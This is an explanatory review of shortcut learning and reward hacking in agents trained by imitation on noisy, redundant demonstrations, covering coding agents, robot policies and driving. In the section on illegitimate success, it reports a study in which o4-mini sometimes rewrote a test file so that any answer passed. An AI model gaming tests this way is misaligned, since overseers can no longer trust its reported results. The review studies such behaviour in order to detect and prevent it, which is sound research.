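# Shortcut learning and hacking in agents trained on noisy, redundant demonstrations

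## What demonstrations, shortcuts and hacks are

An agent is a program that carries out a task through a series of actions, observing the result of each before choosing the next. Examples include coding assistants and the programs that control robot arms and self-driving cars. Many agents are first trained on demonstrations, which are records of a person, a program or another model doing the task. This is called imitation learning, and it is useful because showing how to do a task is often easier than defining a score for it.

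Its weakness is that the agent learns from whatever the records contain. Records of real attempts include mistakes, detours, luck and sometimes cheating, and they often repeat one another. An agent may learn a shortcut, which is a rule that fits the records but has little to do with the task. It may also learn a hack, which is a way to pass the check without doing the work. Both can look like success for a long time.

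### From records to a policy

A trajectory is the record of one attempt at a task. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, writes it as the task description followed by alternating responses and observations. A response contains some reasoning and an action, such as a command that opens a file. The observation is what the action returns, such as the file's text. A demonstration is a trajectory used as an example to imitate. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action given everything so far.

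Behaviour cloning turns imitation into a prediction problem. It cuts the demonstrations into N pairs, each consisting of a history h (what the demonstrator had seen and done so far) and the action a that the demonstrator took next. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the demonstrated action:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid h_i)$$

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, which training changes to make L smaller. With natural logarithms, a demonstrated action adds about 0.11 to the sum if the policy gave it probability 0.9, about 0.69 at probability 0.5, and about 4.6 at 0.01, so the loss rises sharply when the policy gives a demonstrated action a very low probability. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that lowering this loss amounts to raising the likelihood of the expert's recorded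 actions under the policy.

No term in the formula depends on whether the action was good. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) allows the "expert" demonstrator to be any policy, not necessarily an optimal one. The loss also covers only situations that the demonstrator encountered. An early mistake can take the agent into a situation that the demonstrations don't cover, where its next guess is likely to be worse. Up to a constant, the standard bound on the lost reward is the error rate times the number of steps times the total reward at stake, so an error rate of 1% over 100 steps makes the bound as large as the whole reward. Foster and colleagues prove that the logarithmic loss above can avoid this dependence on the number of steps, provided that the total reward has a fixed range and the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy.

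A language model's actions are text, made up of tokens (words or pieces of words). *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) treats behaviour cloning with this loss as an instance of next-token prediction, the task language models are already trained on. Trajectory fine-tuning is therefore ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with trajectories as the text. An action's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and if the loss is averaged over tokens, a long command counts for more than a short one.

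Usually only the tokens that the agent wrote count towards the loss, and the observations serve as context. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, treats this rule as non-negotiable, arguing that a model trained to predict tool results learns to invent web pages and confirmation screens instead of calling the tool. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) present some evidence against the rule in *Don't Mask the Environment*. They fine-tuned models on 50,000 command-line trajectories and included the observations in the loss. At first, these models did about as well as models trained the usual way. After further training by reinforcement learning, the 4-billion-parameter version solved 7.2% of a set of unfamiliar command-line tasks at the first attempt, against 5.6% for its conventional counterpart. The 8-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than its counterpart with a single attempt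 but better with sixteen.

Demonstrations for coding agents often come from a stronger "teacher" model. The teacher attempts many tasks, an automatic check such as a test suite runs on each result, and the developers keep only the trajectories that pass, a process called outcome filtering. Papers also call it rejection sampling fine-tuning or, as in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024), filtered behaviour cloning. Developers usually filter because failed runs would teach the agent to imitate wrong actions, which is the reason *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives. But the filter keeps or discards whole trajectories, so the agent is trained to imitate every step of a passing run and never sees the good steps in failing ones.

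Reinforcement learning often comes next. The model now attempts tasks itself, and training raises the probability of the attempts that score higher. Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) follow the full sequence in *Marathoner*. They built coding tasks from 100,000 pull requests (proposed changes to software projects) and had the teacher model Kimi K3 attempt them through three different agent programs, so that the student would not fit just one. They fine-tuned a model on the runs that passed every test, then applied reinforcement learning with the same kind of tests as the reward. Passing the tests does not fully establish that a trajectory is correct, though they write that their filter ensures this. *From Patches to Trajectories* cites audits in which some passing solutions reflected weak tests or leaked answers, and it describes runs that got through filtering after using up their allowed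 steps and passing by accident.

### Noise and redundancy

Noise means steps in a demonstration that a careful teacher would not want copied. The simplest kind is a wrong action, such as editing the wrong file or closing a gripper on air. Wrong actions occur in successful runs as well as failed ones, because an agent can make a mistake and then recover. The recovery may be worth learning from, since it covers a situation that flawless demonstrations never reach, but training on the whole run also teaches the learner to imitate the mistake.

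Wasted steps neither harm the result nor contribute to it. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) look for several forms of waste in the trajectories of coding agents, including blind retries, needless exploration and going round in circles. They call a run a "Lucky Pass" if it passes its tests through a weak process, such as skipping verification or jumping between exploring, editing and testing in no sensible order. To find these runs, they score each trajectory against a reference built from other passing runs at the same task and apply a cut-off. The label describes the process, so the solution itself may still be sound. It also depends on the reference, so a bad habit that most passing runs share would presumably look normal.

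An illegitimate success is worse, because the task remains undone. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model could edit both the solution file and the test file. When it found no answer, it occasionally altered the test so that anything would pass, and outcome filtering kept those trajectories along with the legitimate ones. A better final check would have caught the altered tests, but not a lucky success, where the final result is fine but the agent reached it in a faulty way.

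Redundancy is repetition that adds little new information about the task. An exact copy of a trajectory doubles its weight in the loss. Near-copies differ in details that do not matter to the task, such as which customer a sequence of clicks is for. They can come from how developers write the tasks. In *SWE-smith* (2025), which generates artificial bugs for agents to fix, bug reports written from fixed templates led to expert trajectories with 31% fewer distinct actions than reports written by a language model.

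Repetition also comes from attempting the same task many times. *SWE-Master* (2026) ran its teacher models between 3 and 12 times on each issue, partly to gauge the issue's difficulty. Keeping only the successful attempts skews the collection towards easy tasks. If the teacher attempts each task ten times, a task it solves nine times yields nine demonstrations, while a task it solves once yields only one. Some developers therefore cap the number of trajectories per task.

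Finally, a single trajectory can contain repeated actions. The SWE-Gym paper counts an agent as stuck in a loop when it takes the same action three times in a row. However, a repeated command can return new information, so rerunning the tests is sensible after an edit but usually not without one. Sahoo and colleagues account for this by labelling the reading of a source file as exploration before the agent has edited that file and as verification afterwards.

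### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates shortcut learning with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other places. It had learned to classify the pictures by the position of the shapes, which fitted the training data just as well as classifying them by shape.

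Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by which data they work on. Some rules fail even on the training data. An overfitted rule works on the training data but fails on new cases of the same kind (in-distribution cases). A shortcut works on both but fails on out-of-distribution cases, which differ systematically from the training data. The intended rule works on all of them. The standard test on held-out data therefore exposes overfitting but not shortcuts, because the held-out data contains the same misleading cue. People decide which rule counts as "intended". In an agent, a shortcut is a rule that predicts the right action from a cue that the task does not depend on.

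In an invented example, a shopping agent learns from 100 demonstrations. In each one, a person searches for an item, looks at a page of ten results, clicks the right one and buys it. The right item is the first result in 95 of the demonstrations, so an agent can match the person's click in those 95 by following the rule "click the first result", without reading any product names. The rule also scores about 95% on new searches of the same kind. If the shop then changes its page so that the right item is equally likely to be in any of the ten places, the rule's score falls to 10%. The change would not affect an agent that compared product names with the request.

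Unlike an agent that learned the shortcut, an overfitted agent that had memorised which product went with each of the 100 requests would score 100% on those requests but have no basis for choosing a product for a new one. The five exceptions in the demonstrations are evidence against the shortcut, though how much they affect training is a separate question.

### Hacks

All 100 people in the example bought the right item, so the shortcut arose without any fault in the scoring. A hack depends on such a fault. Training uses a proxy reward, such as whether the tests pass, while the developers care about the true reward, which is whether the agent did the task. Khalifa and colleagues define a hack as a trajectory with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. In their number puzzle, a few lines of code hidden from the model can compute the true reward exactly, but most real tasks have no similarly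 easy check.

Other definitions concern whole policies. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of rewards hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. In their example, a robot should clean three rooms, each worth one point, but the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning only the other two rooms earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. A robot that switches from those two rooms to the attic therefore raises its proxy reward but cleans less. If the robot may follow any policy, including randomised ones, a pair is not hackable only if one of the rewards is constant. This result shows when hacking is possible, but not whether training will find the hack.

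In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), reward hacking instead occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than some base policy, such as typical human behaviour. An agent might cheat on one task in twenty but have become much better at the other nineteen. It is not reward hacking by this definition, but it has produced hacks by that of Khalifa and colleagues. Their definition is more useful for training data because it applies to each trajectory, so it can be used to identify bad demonstrations.

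Suppose the shopping agent attempts the same 100 tasks with its first-result rule, and the checker records a success whenever a purchase goes through. The agent buys something every time, so the checker records 100 successes, even though the agent clicked the wrong item in 5 of the tasks. Outcome filtering keeps all 100 trajectories. If they become demonstrations for the next agent, the contamination rate, meaning the share of training trajectories that contain a hack, is 5%. On the rearranged page, the checker would still record a 100% success rate, but only 10% of the orders would be for the right item.

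A stricter checker that compares the purchase with the request would remove the five hacks. In all 95 remaining trajectories, the right item is the first result, so the shortcut would fit the data perfectly.

### Overlaps and neighbouring failures

The agent's five wrong purchases are both a shortcut and a hack, because a misleading cue produced them and a lax checker approved them. Geirhos and colleagues describe reward hacking in general as shortcut learning in agents, and one of their examples is a program that paused a game of Tetris so that it would never lose. This description is fair in a broad sense, but pausing prevents a loss on every Tetris board, and it is a bad way of playing even if no cue changes. Similarly, rewriting a test file works on any puzzle as long as the file can be edited. Testing an agent on unfamiliar cases may therefore not reveal a hack, but independently checking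 its results would. The reverse is true of a shortcut, because its results are correct until the cue moves.

Lack of skill is a different problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order while accompanied by an expert that knew the order. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a partner that took the spheres in the wrong order, the agent steered skilfully round the obstacles but followed its partner and lost reward. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning competent pursuit of the wrong goal after training with a correct reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list it among the synonyms and close relatives of reward hacking. This obscures a useful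 distinction, since the reward in the sphere task had no loophole.

Goal misgeneralization is more closely related to shortcuts. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares it to image or text models that rely on unreliable features, which work in-distribution but fail outside it. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new setting and that its behaviour fit some other goal. In one of their examples, they showed the language model Gopher ten demonstration dialogues about sums with exactly two unknowns, in which the model asks for the missing values before answering. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer. It could do the arithmetic, but it had picked up the habit of asking first.

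By this standard, the shopping agent's 10% on the rearranged page has more than one possible explanation. If the agent cannot match product names to requests at all, it has a shortcut and lacks the skill. If it can but clicks the first result anyway, it is competently pursuing the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues suggest, provisionally, that a model has a capability if a little further tuning can bring it out. Testing this would mean briefly training the shopping agent on rearranged pages, then comparing it with an agent that starts from scratch.

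## Why training data can fail to rule out a shortcut

Suppose the right item had been the first result in all 100 shopping demonstrations. The rules "click the first result" and "click the product that matches the request" would then give the same click every time, and so the same behaviour-cloning loss. Another 100,000 demonstrations of the same kind would not distinguish the rules, because they give different clicks only on pages where the matching product is not the first result.

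Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that several models do equally well in training but behave differently in use. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), a paper on language models, argues that the next-token loss gives identical gradients for a shortcut and for the causal rule. This is true of gradients with respect to the model's output probabilities. But training adjusts the model's parameters, and a network may reach one rule more easily than the other, so equal loss does not make the two rules equally likely to be learned.

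### The price of ignoring an instruction

Most shortcuts give a different output from the intended rule on some training examples, so it matters how much this raises the training loss. In *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) work out this increase for vision-language-action models (VLAs), robot policies that take camera images v and a written instruction ℓ and output a movement a.

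Their argument uses conditional entropy. H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. It is zero if the image settles the instruction, and ln 4, or about 1.39, if the image leaves four equally likely instructions. The lowest average loss that a policy can reach with both inputs is H(a | v, ℓ), and with the image alone it is H(a | v). The gap between them satisfies

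$$H(a\mid v)-H(a\mid v,\ell)=H(\ell\mid v)-H(\ell\mid v,a)\le H(\ell\mid v)\le\varepsilon$$

The equality holds because, given the image, the instruction carries exactly as much information about the action as the action carries about the instruction. That amount cannot exceed the uncertainty about the instruction given the image. So if the image nearly determines the instruction, with H(ℓ | v) ≤ ε, a policy can ignore the instruction and raise its loss by at most ε. Xu and colleagues give the example of a drawer. If one is in view, the instruction is probably to open or close it, and if the drawer is shut, the instruction is very probably to open it.

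Xu and colleagues trace the problem to an imbalance in robot data, where a demonstration has many camera frames but only one instruction. But ε is small because similar scenes nearly always come with the same instruction. The imbalance alone would not make it small, since a thousand frames of a table with four objects on it do not show which object the robot should fetch, at least until the arm starts to move.

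To measure this, they trained a classifier to guess the instruction from a randomly chosen frame. On data with ten instructions from LIBERO, a standard simulated benchmark, the instruction's remaining entropy was 1.6 × 10⁻⁹. On their own more varied pick-and-place dataset, with 75 instructions, it was 0.072. An overconfident classifier would make both figures too low, but the difference between them is very large.

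Even 0.072 is small, and an average over frames can hide the few frames where the policy needs the instruction. Suppose 95% of frames reveal the instruction, because the arm is already moving towards the object, and in the other 5% four instructions are equally likely. The average is then 0.05 × 1.39, or about 0.07. A policy that ignored the instruction would lose very little on this measure, but it would start towards the wrong object three times in four.

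The bound shows that a vision-only policy can achieve low loss, but it doesn't show that training produces one. Xu and colleagues still conclude that the trained model ends up using vision alone. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, more carefully states that training is biased toward the vision-only solution when the part of the model that produces movements starts from random parameters. *LangForce* (2026) states the same inequality in terms of mutual information and concludes that a small H(ℓ | v) prevents the model from learning any further dependence on the instruction. That conclusion is too strong, because a policy that uses the instruction correctly also reaches the minimum loss.

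### What copies change

In the original shopping example, where 5 of the 100 demonstrations contradict the first-result rule, a policy that uses only the position of each result minimizes its average loss by giving the first one a probability of 0.95 and spreading the remaining 0.05 over the other nine. That loss is about 0.31 per click. A policy that also reads product names can bring it close to zero, a reduction of about 0.31 per click.

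If each of the 95 agreeing demonstrations is copied until there are ten of each, the collection grows to 955, and the 5 corrective demonstrations fall from 5% of the training signal to about 0.5%. The best position-only policy now has an average loss of about 0.044. The advantage of reading product names has shrunk to a seventh of its earlier size, although the collection covers the same searches as before.

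The five corrective demonstrations are still in the data, and a large enough network can fit them if it trains for long enough. Each one still appears once per full pass through the data. But if the developers fix the number of training steps rather than the number of passes, the agent trains on each one about a tenth as often.

The agent can also fit the five corrective demonstrations in more than one way. It can learn to read product names, or it can memorise those five requests and click the first result on all others. Including each corrective demonstration ten times and the other 95 once would raise the corrective share to about a third (50 of 145) and increase the training loss from always clicking the first result. But reading and memorising would both still fit the repeated demonstrations, so distinguishing them requires new exceptions.

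### Pooling collections from different places

Near-copies also arise when a laboratory records many demonstrations with the same camera, table and objects. Large robot datasets pool collections of this kind, and pooling can create a correlation that none of the collections has on its own. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, analyse this with two variables. One, u, stands for factors that matter to the task, such as which object the robot should pick up. The other, v, stands for factors that do not, such as the camera's viewpoint. Their measure of correlation is normalised mutual information:

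$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}$$

I(u, v) is the amount of information, in bits, that u and v share. The normalised version runs from 0, when the variables are independent, to 1, when each determines the other. Xing and colleagues assume that u and v are independent within each sub-dataset and that every sub-dataset has equal weight in the pool. They then prove results for a pool of two sub-datasets.

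Their first proposition concerns sub-datasets that have no value of either variable in common, so that each laboratory has its own objects and its own viewpoints. It gives

$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{4}{C+4},\qquad C=H(u_1)+H(u_2)+H(v_1)+H(v_2)$$

with entropies in bits. The derivation is short. A viewpoint reveals which laboratory a demonstration came from, which is one bit, and by the independence assumption it reveals nothing else about the object. So I(u, v) = 1. The entropy of u in the pool is the average of its entropies in the two laboratories plus one bit for which laboratory it is, and the same goes for v. Putting these into the definition gives the formula.

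If each laboratory uses k equally likely objects and k equally likely viewpoints, every entropy is log₂ k and the formula becomes 1/(1 + log₂ k). The table also shows how much worse the robot does if it ignores the instruction. This assumes that the viewpoint is the only clue in the image to which object the robot should pick up, and that each object needs a different action.

| Values per factor, k | Normalised mutual information | Mutual information (bits) | Cost of ignoring the instruction (bits) |
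|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
| 16 | 1/5 | 1 | 4 |

The mutual information between viewpoint and object stays the same as the number of objects per laboratory, k, increases, because the viewpoint still rules out every object from the other laboratory. Adding objects does make the shortcut less sufficient. At k = 1 the viewpoint alone determines the object, while at k = 16 it leaves 16 candidates, and the policy needs the instruction to choose between them. But the policy could still learn never to reach for one laboratory's objects from the other's viewpoints.

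Overlap between laboratories can weaken the link between viewpoint and object. Suppose two laboratories each use a single, different viewpoint and two equally likely objects. If all four objects are different, the viewpoint gives one bit of information about the object, and the normalised mutual information is 2/3. If the laboratories share one object, the viewpoint gives only half a bit, and the normalised mutual information falls to 0.4.

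The second proposition generalises this. Let S be the total probability that the two sub-datasets give to values they share, added up over both variables, so that S runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 4 (everything in common). Xing and colleagues state that

$$\bar I(u,v)\le 1-\frac{C}{C+(4-S)}$$

In the example with one shared object, C = 2 and S = 1, so the bound is 0.6, which is above the true value of 0.4. But the proposition is false in general. Suppose both laboratories use the same two viewpoints and the same two objects, but one uses the left viewpoint and the mug 99% of the time each, while the other uses each 1% of the time. All the viewpoints and objects are shared, so S = 4 and the bound is 0, but the true value is about 0.86.

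The proof wrongly assumes that because the variables are independent in each sub-dataset, they are also independent in the pool for shared values. That step is valid if shared values are equally common in both sub-datasets. Making the collections overlap is therefore not enough by itself. A few demonstrations from the other laboratory's viewpoint would count as complete overlap in the formula but leave most of the correlation in place.

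Real collections can also violate the assumption of independence within a sub-dataset. If a laboratory adds viewpoints but films each task only from its own set, the new viewpoints make the task easier to guess from the image. Xing and colleagues describe this as splitting one sub-dataset into many smaller ones, and their robot experiments show the same harmful effect.

### One instruction, different scenes

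A policy can also take the opposite shortcut and select a stored movement from the instruction alone, regardless of what the scene requires. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou et al., 2026) explains this through conditional action support, the range of expert trajectories in the data for a given instruction. The support is narrow if every demonstration of "put the bowl on the plate" starts with the bowl beside the stove and follows roughly the same path, and wider if the data include scenes where the same instruction requires different actions.

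When demonstrations cover a narrow range of situations, a policy that uses the instruction only to select a memorized movement fits them as well as one that finds the bowl. Chen and colleagues note that in most of the LIBERO task suites, either the instruction or the scene layout is enough to identify the task, so the data permit shortcuts based on either one. In the Goal suite, ten tasks share one scene, so the policy cannot identify the task from the layout, but it can still use the instruction to select a memorized movement.

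The support is the set of actions that appear in the data, so more copies do not widen it. Fifty recordings of the bowl beside the stove, each with slightly different hand movements, still belong to one family of trajectories. Similarly, a thousand copies of someone buying a kettle from the same list of results are consistent with "for a kettle, click the first result". A page that lists the kettle seventh contradicts that rule. The agent could memorise that page too, but each further arrangement gives it more to memorise, while the rule "click the result whose name matches the request" stays the same length.

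Chen and colleagues add the condition that the policy's observations must show which action each scene requires. If the bowl is on the left in one demonstration and on the right in another, but the two scenes look the same on camera, the data pair the same observation with two different actions. Such demonstrations rule out the lookup but don't give the policy anything better to learn.

### Noise that averages out and noise that becomes a rule

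Some errors in demonstrations largely cancel, while others teach the policy a wrong rule. Write a recorded action as a = a\*(x) + n, where x is everything the policy observes, a\*(x) is the right action and n is the demonstrator's error. For a policy that outputs a single number and trains on squared error, the best prediction for each x is the mean of the recorded actions:

$$\mathbb{E}[a\mid x]=a^*(x)+\mathbb{E}[n\mid x]$$

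The last term vanishes if the error averages zero for every observation the policy can receive. Suppose operators place a gripper with a random error of about 1 cm. The average of 100 independent attempts at the same placement is typically off by about 0.1 cm. Copying ten attempts ten times also gives 100 records, but their average is still typically off by about 0.3 cm. Repetition therefore makes a dataset seem to average out more noise than it does.

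Errors that depend on something the policy can see do not average out. If operators overshoot by 2 cm whenever the camera is on the left, the best-fitting policy does the same. More data of the same kind only makes it learn the overshoot more precisely.

Clicks and commands can't be usefully averaged, so a policy can learn even random errors. If demonstrators click a wrong link 5% of the time for no visible reason, the policy with the lowest logarithmic loss also gives wrong links a total probability of 5%. Always taking the most probable action would remove these errors, but sampling from the policy would reproduce them, with about a 64% chance of at least one wrong click over 20 steps.

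The robot models that Chen and colleagues study use flow matching, a method that learns to turn random numbers into an action step by step. This lets them reproduce a spread of recorded actions instead of their mean, which helps when a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, since the mean of a left-hand path and a right-hand path may run straight into the obstacle. Reproducing the spread can also preserve an operator's jitter.

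Hacks in demonstrations probably follow a pattern. In the number puzzles of Khalifa and colleagues, o4-mini tampered with the tests when it could not find an answer. A model that imitates those trajectories can therefore learn both how to cheat and when to do it.

Irrelevant changes in the scene can also create a shortcut if they coincide with changes in the task. Xing and colleagues compare collections within Open X-Embodiment, a large pool of robot data. In Language Table, the lighting changed occasionally but independently of the task, which they judge harmless. In a collection from a Berkeley laboratory, human activity changed the background when the task changed, so the background became a clue to the task. An agent can also create such clues through its own habits during reinforcement learning, an effect called policy confounding.

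### Which of the fitting rules training picks

The theory so far describes which rules the data allow, and the intended rule is usually among them. Predicting a shortcut therefore requires a further assumption about which rules networks tend to learn. In the stars-and-moons example of Geirhos and colleagues, the network could also have counted white pixels, because the moons were smaller than the stars, but it learned to use location. A convolutional network could not have used the location shortcut, because it applies the same small filters across the whole image. The rule a network learns thus depends on its design as well as on the data. Geirhos and colleagues also list the loss function and the training procedure as influences. For instance, the usual classification loss encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

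Xing and colleagues show that in a linear model with weights that start at zero, the first update to a feature's weight is proportional to the feature's covariance with the target. If two features are equally predictive, the more conspicuous one, which varies over a wider range, gets the larger first update.

When two features fit the training data equally well, their scale can determine which one the model relies on more. Let the target y be +1 or −1, and let the relevant feature u equal y and the irrelevant feature v equal 3y throughout the training data. The model predicts w₁u + w₂v, so any weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 fit perfectly. Gradient descent on squared error, starting from zero, changes the two weights in the ratio 1 to 3 at every step and ends at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3. The irrelevant feature then supplies nine-tenths of the prediction. If the features later conflict, with u = 1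 and v = −3, the model predicts −0.8, which has the same sign as the irrelevant feature.

Xing and colleagues suggest that this is why robot policies follow images over instructions, since the datasets in Open X-Embodiment differ more in their images than in their wording. Their analysis covers only the start of training in a linear model, so this explanation is a plausible guess for a large vision-language-action model.

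Networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones, or instead of them, which is called simplicity bias. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) summarises evidence that two-layer networks tended to rely on only a few combinations of their inputs, and that transformers, the design behind most language models, typically learned interactions between a few inputs before interactions between many. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes controlled experiments in which non-linear networks, especially deeper ones, had a stronger bias towards shortcuts, and a theoretical analysis in which linear models were unbiased. The theoretical result seems to conflict with the linear example above, unless "bias" has a different meaning in the two analyses.

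Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn the idea into a formula. They treat learning as finding the shortest description of the data. A rule p costs L(p) bits to describe, plus D(p) extra bits for each of the N examples because its predictions are imperfect:

$$\text{cost}(p)=L(p)+N\cdot D(p)$$

With few examples, the description length of the rule dominates the total, which favors a simple shortcut. The total favors the intended rule once the number of examples, N, exceeds the rule's extra description length divided by the bits it saves per example. If the intended rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.5 bits per example, the switch happens at 4,000 examples. If the shortcut is more accurate, so that the saving is only 0.05 bits, the switch happens at 40,000. If the shortcut makes no errors in training, the saving is zero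 and the switch never happens.

The formula assumes independent examples, so copies do not count as more data. In the shopping example, the total advantage of reading product names across 100 searches is about 31 (in the natural-logarithm units of the loss). Copies bring the collection to 955 searches but raise the advantage only to about 42, which is about a third more evidence against the shortcut. With 955 independent searches, the advantage would be about 294.

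Marty and colleagues tested their account on handwritten digits. The network had to decide whether a digit was smaller or greater than five, and the digit's colour gave a simple but unreliable clue. Networks trained on small datasets relied on colour, while those trained on larger ones relied on shape. In a second version, the images also carried watermarks that predicted the answer better than shape did, but only for a network that had memorised many patterns. Reliance on shape peaked at an intermediate amount of data, beyond which networks came to rely on the watermarks instead. Adding data can therefore rule out a simple shortcut, but adding still more can lead a network to learn a complicated one.

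Across the experiment's settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The experiment measured a cue's complexity by how much data a network needed to learn it on its own. The result therefore shows that when cues compete, networks use the cue that takes less data to learn separately, not that they prefer what a person would call simple. The theory also assumes that each rule uses separate features and that one rule replaces another abruptly, whereas the networks shifted gradually and could mix cues. The task was image classification, which involves no sequence of actions.

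Simplicity bias can be helpful. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) cites work in which a stronger built-in preference for simple functions improved results on image tasks, and argues that the effect varies by type of task.

How simple a rule is for a model also depends on what the model has already learned. Marty and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that pretraining makes complex rules simpler for a model, so that it can adopt them with less data. An untrained network would need many examples to learn to match product names with requests. A language model can probably do this already, so it might learn the intended rule from demonstrations that would only teach an untrained network to click the first result.

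## Early experiments on imitators that copy the wrong cue

By 2019, several research groups had noticed that driving policies could get worse when they received more information, such as a record of the recent past. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with a car whose camera films both the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so a policy can predict braking in the recordings by looking at the light. When the policy drives, the light comes on only after it has braked, so it never starts to brake. The same network trained with the dashboard covered has to learn from the road instead.

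They call this causal confusion. The policy treats something that merely accompanies the expert's action (a nuisance correlate) as the cause of that action.

### Adding a misleading cue

To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues trained policies on five tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), making a simulated one-legged robot hop (Hopper), and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, one policy received the usual observations, and another also received the expert's previous action, as an extra number or as a symbol drawn on the game screen. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

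In all five tasks, the policies with the extra information earned less reward. They either needed many more demonstrations to catch up or failed completely. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action predicted held-out demonstrations better than the one that did not, but it played worse.

Correlations in the demonstrations did not show which inputs caused the expert's actions. In MountainCar, the expert's action shared 0.65 bits of information with the previous action, and 0.38 and 0.71 bits with the two inputs the expert used. The previous action, a misleading cue, therefore looked more relevant than one of the true causes. A standard statistical method measures how much information each input adds about the expert's action once the previous state and action are known. It gave values near zero for all three inputs, because the previous state and action largely determined them.

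De Haan and colleagues therefore used interventions, changing something and observing the result. They first trained a single network, each time hiding a random subset of its inputs and marking which ones were hidden. With n inputs, this network contains a policy for each of the 2ⁿ possible subsets. They ran the policy for one subset, recorded its total reward, and fitted a linear model that predicted reward from the inputs in use. They used the model to choose the next subset, repeated this many times, and kept the subset with the highest predicted reward.

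In MountainCar and Hopper, this procedure found exactly the true causes after tens of episodes. For the games, each image was first compressed into 30 or 50 variables. The procedure then eliminated the disadvantage caused by the added symbol in Pong and UpNDown, and reduced it in Enduro. A second version used the expert's choice of action in situations where the candidate policies disagreed. This helped in MountainCar and Hopper but not in the games.

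Both versions need more than recordings: one needs a reward from trial runs, and the other needs an expert to query. Both also need inputs that separate causes from nuisances. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's inputs together, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

Later researchers applied causal methods to richer inputs. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that its method cut cases of cars failing to restart by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30%. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) builds a search for causes into a modern robot policy, but its image encoder outputs 153,600 numbers, too many for the search to try every subset. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses records of where people looked to direct the policy's attention.

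### The car that stays stopped

Demonstrations can also contain a misleading cue that nobody added. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained policies on recordings of an automated expert in CARLA, a driving simulator. In the recordings, a stationary car nearly always stays stationary in the next frame. The policies learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, so a car that stopped at a red light often failed to start again. Codevilla and colleagues called this the inertia problem.

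In a comparison of training sets of 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours, the share of episodes that failed through inertia rose with the amount of data. Most of the best results came from training on 10 hours. The proposed explanation is that the extra hours mostly repeated common situations, so the variety of the data did not grow in proportion to its size.

They reduced the problem by also training the network to predict the car's speed from the image, which encourages it to use visual signs of motion. In an unfamiliar town and weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Some cars still got stuck. Two policies trained on identical data with different random seeds also failed in different ways. One collided more often, and the other tended to stop for no reason.

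In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) traced some failures of imitation learning to policies that copy the expert's previous action, and called this the copycat problem. They expected it when successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can infer the previous action from recent observations.

Suppose a demonstration records ten actions per second, and the driver brakes at a red light for 30 seconds, then accelerates for 30 seconds after it turns green. The rule of repeating the driver's previous action is wrong in only one of 599 predictions, when the driver sets off. A policy can follow this rule by comparing two frames and braking if the car has not moved.

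A policy that has learned to brake when the car is stationary gets stuck at traffic lights. After it stops at a red light, its two input frames show a stationary car, so it brakes. When the light turns green, the car is still stationary, so it brakes again. Braking keeps the car stationary, which makes the policy continue to brake. In the recordings the driver eventually drove off, but no one intervenes when the policy is driving.

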